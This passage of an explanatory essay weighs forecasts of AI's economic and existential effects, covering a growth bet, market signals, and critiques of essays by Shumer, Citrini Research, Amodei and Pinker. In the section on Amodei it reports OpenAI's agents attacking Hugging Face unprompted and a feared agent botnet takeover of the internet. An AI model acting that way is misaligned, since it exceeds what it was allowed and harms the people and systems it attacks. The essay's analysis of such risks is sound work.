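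The medians also leave out a great deal of doubt. Assuming rapid progress, economists gave ranges for annual growth in 2050 that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, and these ran from 1 to 7 percent. Even 7 percent is less than half of what believers in explosive growth expect. None of the survey's forecasts for 2030 or 2050 can be checked yet, and all the answers predate METR's findings at Anthropic and the mathematical results of 2026.

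### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it does not. MacAskill's side staked a total of $60,000, and Moll's side staked $240,000.

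MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. At those four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of explosive growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side for anyone who thinks it is below. MacAskill therefore didn't have to believe that explosive growth was likely. If he put the chance at 30 percent, he would expect to gain $5,000 on average. If Moll put it at 5 percent, Moll would expect to gain $7,500.

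The two sides measure growth from the previous peak, so that a recovery from a recession alone cannot decide the bet. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rebounded to 104 in a year, it would have risen by more than 15 percent that year but would be only 4 percent above its peak. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

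The threshold is very high. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with total growth of 15.4 percent in 2030, would fall just short of it if the population grew by half a percent that year. Growth of 10 percent a year from 2029 would confirm much of the fast-change view, but Moll and Ho would still win the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine.

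The 20 percent is also an imperfect measure of belief. Money is worth less to people who expect everybody to become rich, so they may demand better odds before betting on explosive growth. People who fear catastrophe may also expect that they could win the bet and never be paid. Somebody might see a 30 percent chance that AI sets off explosive growth but think that in a third of those cases it would destroy society before anybody could pay. With MacAskill's stake, that person would have a 20 percent chance of winning $40,000 and a 70 percent chance of losing $10,000, so the expected gain would fall from $5,000 to $1,000.

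Bryan Caplan, a sceptical economist who has made several public bets, separates forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he admits that he will probably lose an earlier bet on AI to Matthew Barnett, but offers him a new one on whether the world economy will grow explosively.

### Can investors bet on catastrophe?

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to turn their fears into predictions that an investor could use. If they know that disaster is coming and market prices do not reflect it, they should be able to profit. Calm markets might be evidence that well-informed people with money at stake do not share the fear.

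The journalist Matthew Yglesias answers him in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). People worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, and buying Nvidia's shares paid off well. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this carries some risk of human extinction. An investor can act only on the first belief, which the optimists share. The opposite bet would be that AI is a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers to be so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

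High share prices are compatible with a serious risk that AI causes human extinction. An investor might see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and a 90 percent chance that share prices triple. Betting against shares would lose money if prices tripled, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay out on the bet.

Interest rates might be more informative. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, the economist Basil Halperin discusses why they might rise if markets expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save for 2035 if they expect to be much richer or dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest models of saving, an extra percentage point of either expected growth or yearly extinction risk adds roughly a point to interest rates.

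This makes interest rates a reasonable test of whether investors expect growth of 15 percent, but a poor test of whether they see a small chance of catastrophe. A risk of 0.5 percent a year would add only about half a percentage point to rates, and changes in government borrowing or inflation could easily hide that. An observer also could not tell from a rise in rates whether investors had become hopeful or afraid.

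Cowen's challenge works better against predictions of lesser disasters. If AI agents emptied bank accounts or brought down a payment system, share prices would fall but markets would keep operating. Mass unemployment would also ruin many companies that depend on wage-earners' spending. People who expect such disasters within a few years can buy insurance against a fall in the market, and it is fair to ask whether they have. Even then, stable prices would only reflect what investors believe, and investors can be as slow to see what AI will do as the superforecasters were.

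### Which way each camp has erred

Sceptics and cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. People who expect fast change, including the heads of AI companies, have more often predicted it too early, especially when forecasting AI's effects on work. The *AI 2027* team has made both mistakes. Its scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than the team found on most of the measures it could check, and the team pushed its dates back just before progress sped up.

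Sceptics' forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate so far, although AI companies' revenue surprised nearly everyone. The sceptics had an easier task, because next year's economy usually resembles this year's. A forecast based on that pattern is usually right, but it would miss a year in which something changed.

The evidence comes from very few results. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. The one success, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about capability, while three of the four failures were about work. With only five results, the true success rate could be between about 1 and 72 percent. The site also chose the most prominent predictions rather than a representative sample. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record, with 33 of its 69 predictions fully correct. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year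 Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from the essay in which Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided.

The results are also correlated. One better model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who misjudged that model is wrong a dozen times for the same reason. The forecasts that divide the camps most are still unresolved. Amodei's unemployment forecast runs until 2030, and Moll and MacAskill may have to wait until early 2034 for a result.

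## How alarmed and sceptical commentary is judged

Most people learn about AI's prospects from essays, which, unlike tournament forecasts, nobody scores. In 2026, people argued publicly and at length about three alarmed texts and one sceptical one. Critics judged these texts by a few tests that anyone can apply to other writing about AI, though the tests have limits.

### Two warnings about work

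Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, compared February 2026 with February 2020, when few people expected a virus overseas to change their lives. Matt Shumer runs an AI start-up and wrote that he was no longer needed for its technical work. He would describe an app, leave for four hours and find it finished. He expected lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works at a screen to have the same experience soon, and cited the AI industry's estimate of one to five years. He accepted that the effects would take time to spread, and much of the essay is practical advice, such as practising with the best model for an hour a day and building up savings. The essay has had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

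Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that Shumer gave no data to show that AI can write whole apps without errors. Shumer's full essay cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they describe 50 percent success on software tasks. Marcus also pointed to a user whose coding agent was sometimes perfect but once replaced her approved sound files with subtly wrong ones. Marcus agreed that something had recently changed. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, found Shumer's evidence almost entirely personal and rejected his comparison with Covid, because AI adoption, unlike the spread of a virus, depends on purchasing departments and regulators.

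Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI is advancing quickly. They object to the fear, which they think makes people miss opportunities and pushes legislators to restrict a useful tool. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone.

Shumer made a testable prediction that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Nine months later, even the best agent on ShellBench was still unreliable at everyday errands. The prediction sometimes holds, as it did for Epoch's chart-making task, but not consistently enough to rely on.

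Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is an imaginary memo from June 2028, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices are 38 percent below their peak. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled. The dismissed workers buy less, so other companies sell less and cut their own staff. Loans to software companies then go bad, and the losses spread to life insurers and threaten mortgages.

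Citrini Research calls this a scenario, not a prediction, but investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip that week may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) argues mainly that AI's ability to improve itself does not make firms adopt it any faster. Advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, and the share of people using AI daily at work looked stable. Automation could make computing power so scarce that it cost more than a worker, in which case firms would keep the worker. Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require, among other things, near-total replacement of labour, no government response and hardly any new investment.

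That sets the bar too high, because unemployment of 10 percent is enough for a severe recession and is far from near-total replacement. Flight also argues that output cannot rise while total spending collapses. This is true by definition, but output in the memo does fall once consumers cut back. Later Gallup data also show daily use at work growing quickly.

A bigger problem for the memo is that policy might prevent the slump it describes. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a LessWrong discussion of the memo, one reader asked why the Federal Reserve could not create money and hand it out. Another replied that it could, but that even a 95 percent chance of the authorities getting it right leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. That reply is a fair defence of the memo as a description of an unlikely danger, but it gives no reason to expect the slump.

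*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an argument in Citrini's favour. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". This is a precedent for the memo's early phase, in which profits boom and wages do not, but not for the crash, because British output kept growing.

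Events are already behind the memo's timeline on one measure. In the memo, output per hour is growing faster by October 2026 than at any time since the 1950s, but actual growth has been close to the post-war average.

### A warning about control and a reply to such warnings

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is that in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

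Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first step. Training would continue, but Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been boasting of a $30 trillion market. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions ranging from calling the essay a marketing ploy to calling for a complete stop. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called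 the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for not being alarmed enough. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will cause human extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) continues his dispute with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In an earlier open letter, Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at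 others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

According to IT之家, Pinker takes some of AI's dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. His position on this is close to Amodei's.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that intelligence can be hard to define at the margins and still obvious at the extremes. A short, fat person may or may not be "bigger" than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cites research in which one general factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. These points are a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds by intelligence, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, because a cleverer scientist still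 has to wait for the results.

### Dates and steps

Critics on both sides ask what will happen and by when. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, objects that Citrini's timetable would require the economy to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has. Pinker remarks that Alexander has given no date for extinction, then notes that *AI 2027*'s most likely year was only six weeks away. But in that scenario 2027 is the year AI overtakes people, and the passage Pinker quotes places the killing in mid-2030.

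It is fair to ask for dates when someone predicts mass unemployment, which would develop over months and appear in statistics. It makes little sense to ask for them when the prediction is of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an engineer correctly believes that a bridge has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would take 35 years for a collapse to become more likely than not, so the engineer cannot honestly name a date, but the owner would be foolish to ignore the warning for that reason. And if the owner heeds the warning and repairs the bridge, there will be no collapse to show that the engineer was right.

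Writers who warn of an AI catastrophe can make their warnings easier to test by naming an earlier event that would make the catastrophe more or less likely. For example, evaluators could test Amodei's fear by September 2027, without waiting for an attack, by checking whether a new model's agents can seize and hold a simulated network. Sceptics should likewise say what a model would have to do to change their minds, because a writer who calls extinction far-fetched will seem right for as long as it hasn't happened, even if the risk is real.

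A second test is whether the writer explains each step from capability to effect. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear extinction add "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains deserve suspicion because their probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe needs six independent steps and each has a 70 percent chance, its overall chance is about 12 percent. But a 12 percent risk of extinction would be appalling, so counting the steps is not enough to dismiss the conclusion.

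Spelling out every step of a scenario does not show that it will happen. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from Citrini's premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both scenarios can be coherent because each author chose how consumers, companies and governments would respond. The scenarios are mainly useful for showing which of those assumptions matter. Citrini's conclusion depends on whether the government replaces the lost spending.

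### Evidence from the wrong place

Flight objects that Citrini treats evidence of what AI can do as evidence of what firms will do with it, and Pavón makes a similar objection to Shumer. The same caution applies to Flight's own figures on job advertisements and daily use, which are good evidence about the labour market of early 2026 but have no bearing on whether AI agents will escape their developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for that concern but almost no evidence for a slump.

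Readers who demand that Amodei's warnings rest on evidence from the stage where the effect would occur should demand the same of his promises. His fear of a botnet meets this standard because it rests on something AI agents did inside an AI company, where the danger would arise. But he inferred from rapid progress in AI that it could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, which fails the standard, and a clinical trial alone can take that long.

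Shumer also generalises from his own trade when he predicts that other office workers are about to experience what programmers did. A computer can test an app far more easily than a legal strategy. Still, people in the first trade to change sometimes do notice early what will later happen in others, and the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that progress is not confined to programming. Experience in one trade is a good reason to check whether others are changing in the same way, but it isn't enough to assume that they are.

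In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) applies a version of this test to Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off much of the autumn's alarm. Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that he can testify to what people inside the laboratories think. But whether humanity will survive the decade is partly a question outside Coxon's expertise. The same limit applies to sceptics such as Pinker, whose knowledge of how human minds work does not by itself qualify him to judge a company's security.

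### Earlier predictions and present interests

Marcus recalls that Shumer once made apparently exaggerated claims about his own AI model, and that others could not replicate them. Alexander likewise reviews Pinker's record. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Later models did the sum easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits to having underestimated language models.

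A bad record should lower confidence in a writer's next prediction of the same kind, but it matters less for other kinds. Pinker was wrong about what AI would be able to do, but his current argument is mostly about whether capable AI would want to dominate people, and nobody has scored his predictions about that.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) applies the test to a whole tradition of predictions. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none of them has. It sensibly adds that each prediction needs its own assessment. The record of failed predictions is better evidence that people enjoy predicting doom than that doom is impossible, because only a civilisation that survived could compile it.

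Karpf and others ask what Amodei gains from his warnings. The warnings might advertise a powerful product or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the document it needs to sell shares.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or higher. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell shares, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, since researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting what societies will do with it.

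A speaker's vested interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, not to believe its opposite. Suppose executives about to sell shares would warn of catastrophe 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 50 percent if it were not. A reader who thought the danger 10 percent likely should raise that to about 12 percent after hearing the warning. If the executives were equally likely to warn either way, the reader should stay at 10 percent.

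Laboratories can also gain from reassurance, which calms customers and discourages regulation. Amodei offered both alarm and reassurance within two months, ahead of the same expected share sale. Self-interest could explain either, so it cannot show readers which of his claims are true. Sceptics have interests as well. Pinker has defended his position since his 2018 book, and Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where Frazier also works. In every case, the best response is to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the writer.

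### Who has to prove what

In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan compares extinction by AI to aliens landing tomorrow, which is possible but appears too unlikely for people to organise their lives around. On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts something unprecedented.

Alexander instead puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Each generation of AI has been better than the last, so he treats further improvement as the default and asks why it should stop just short of human ability. Kaplan starts from how rarely anything threatens humanity and Alexander from how steadily AI has improved, and both are reasonable starting points.

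Aliens are a poor comparison for AI in one respect, because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI. But Alexander's default assumption is only about how capable AI will become. He still has to show that very capable AI would be likely to kill people, which he cannot do with a trend in test scores.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the media often treat insiders' fears as settled expertise and put critics in a "sceptics box". The complaint is fair, but deferring to a famous sceptic would be no better. Anyone who wants others to act on a claim should have to support it, whether the claim is that AI is dangerous or that companies can safely carry on.

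### Acting on unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter in July 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers use past frequencies, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers calculate the risk from an asteroid with a well-tested theory of its motion, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third way is expert judgement, but nobody can check how well experts judge events this rare.

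Scores do not help much in judging forecasts of unlikely events. A forecaster who gives ten independent one-in-a-thousand events a 1 percent chance each has exaggerated every risk tenfold, but has a 99 percent chance of an excellent score because none of the ten will happen. Alexander, who gives a probability of one in five or more, and Kaplan, who brings up aliens, disagree about as widely as one would expect when scores help so little.

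The AI Futures Project objects to the category of "speculative" risks on the grounds that uncertainty is no reason to set a danger aside, and this objection also applies here. Simple arithmetic supports it, since someone who thinks a danger's true probability is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent should act for now as if it were 2 percent.

How much an unreliable number matters depends on the costs of the two possible errors, which are to restrict harmless AI and to leave dangerous AI alone. A precaution is worth taking if

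probability of catastrophe × share of the risk it removes × cost of catastrophe > cost of the precaution

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as halting the most advanced AI for several years, and the halt would remove half the risk. The halt is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 2 percent. Outside evaluators might remove only a hundredth of the risk, but if they cost a thousandth as much as the halt, they are worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 percent. Someone who can only narrow the probability to between 0.2 and 20 percent should support the evaluators but cannot tell whether the halt is worthwhile.

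Caution can also lead to deaths. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that slowing AI might deprive people of tools against pandemics and asteroids. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure was found a few years later. If the halt in the example also left a 0.5 percent chance of some equally bad catastrophe that AI would have prevented, the probability needed to justify the halt would rise from 2 to 3 percent. Since halting and continuing could then both lead to catastrophe, the claim that "extinction would be infinitely bad" is no longer enough to decide between them.

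Narayanan and Kapoor are right that today's estimates are too uncertain to justify the most expensive policies by themselves, but the AI Futures Project is also right that this uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing. They disagree about how long it is safe to wait for better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience and research makes sense if there are years left for both, but much of that research would arrive too late if Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right.

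### The four texts compared

| Test | Shumer | Citrini Research | Amodei | Pinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen, and when? | Upheaval in office work in one to five years, loosely defined | Exact figures for June 2028, offered as a scenario | A botnet that could be possible by September 2027 | Extinction is improbable, which only a catastrophe could refute |
| Steps from capability to effect | Names obstacles but does not estimate them | Detailed, but weak on government policy | Clear for a cyberattack, thin for curing diseases | Disputes the step from greater intelligence to domination |
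| Evidence from the right stage? | No, mostly one person's use of AI | Little, since most of its data are invented | Yes for loss of control, no for cures | Relies heavily on general arguments about intelligence |
| Generalises from own trade? | Yes, from programming | Partly, from software companies to all office work | Partly, from AI research to medicine | Partly, from psychology to machines |
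| Earlier predictions | Claims for his own model that others could not replicate | Spotted AI and weight-loss drugs early as investments | Too early on how soon AI would write most code | Underestimated language models, as he admits |
| Possible gain | Customers and followers | Subscribers | Investors' and regulators' favour, though slowing could cost Anthropic its lead | Vindication of a position he has held since 2018 |
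| Burden of proof | Met for rapid progress in coding, not for all office work | Met for a possible slump, not for a likely one | Met for outside evaluators, not for the claim that risks can become very small | Met against confident predictions of doom, not for ignoring the risk |
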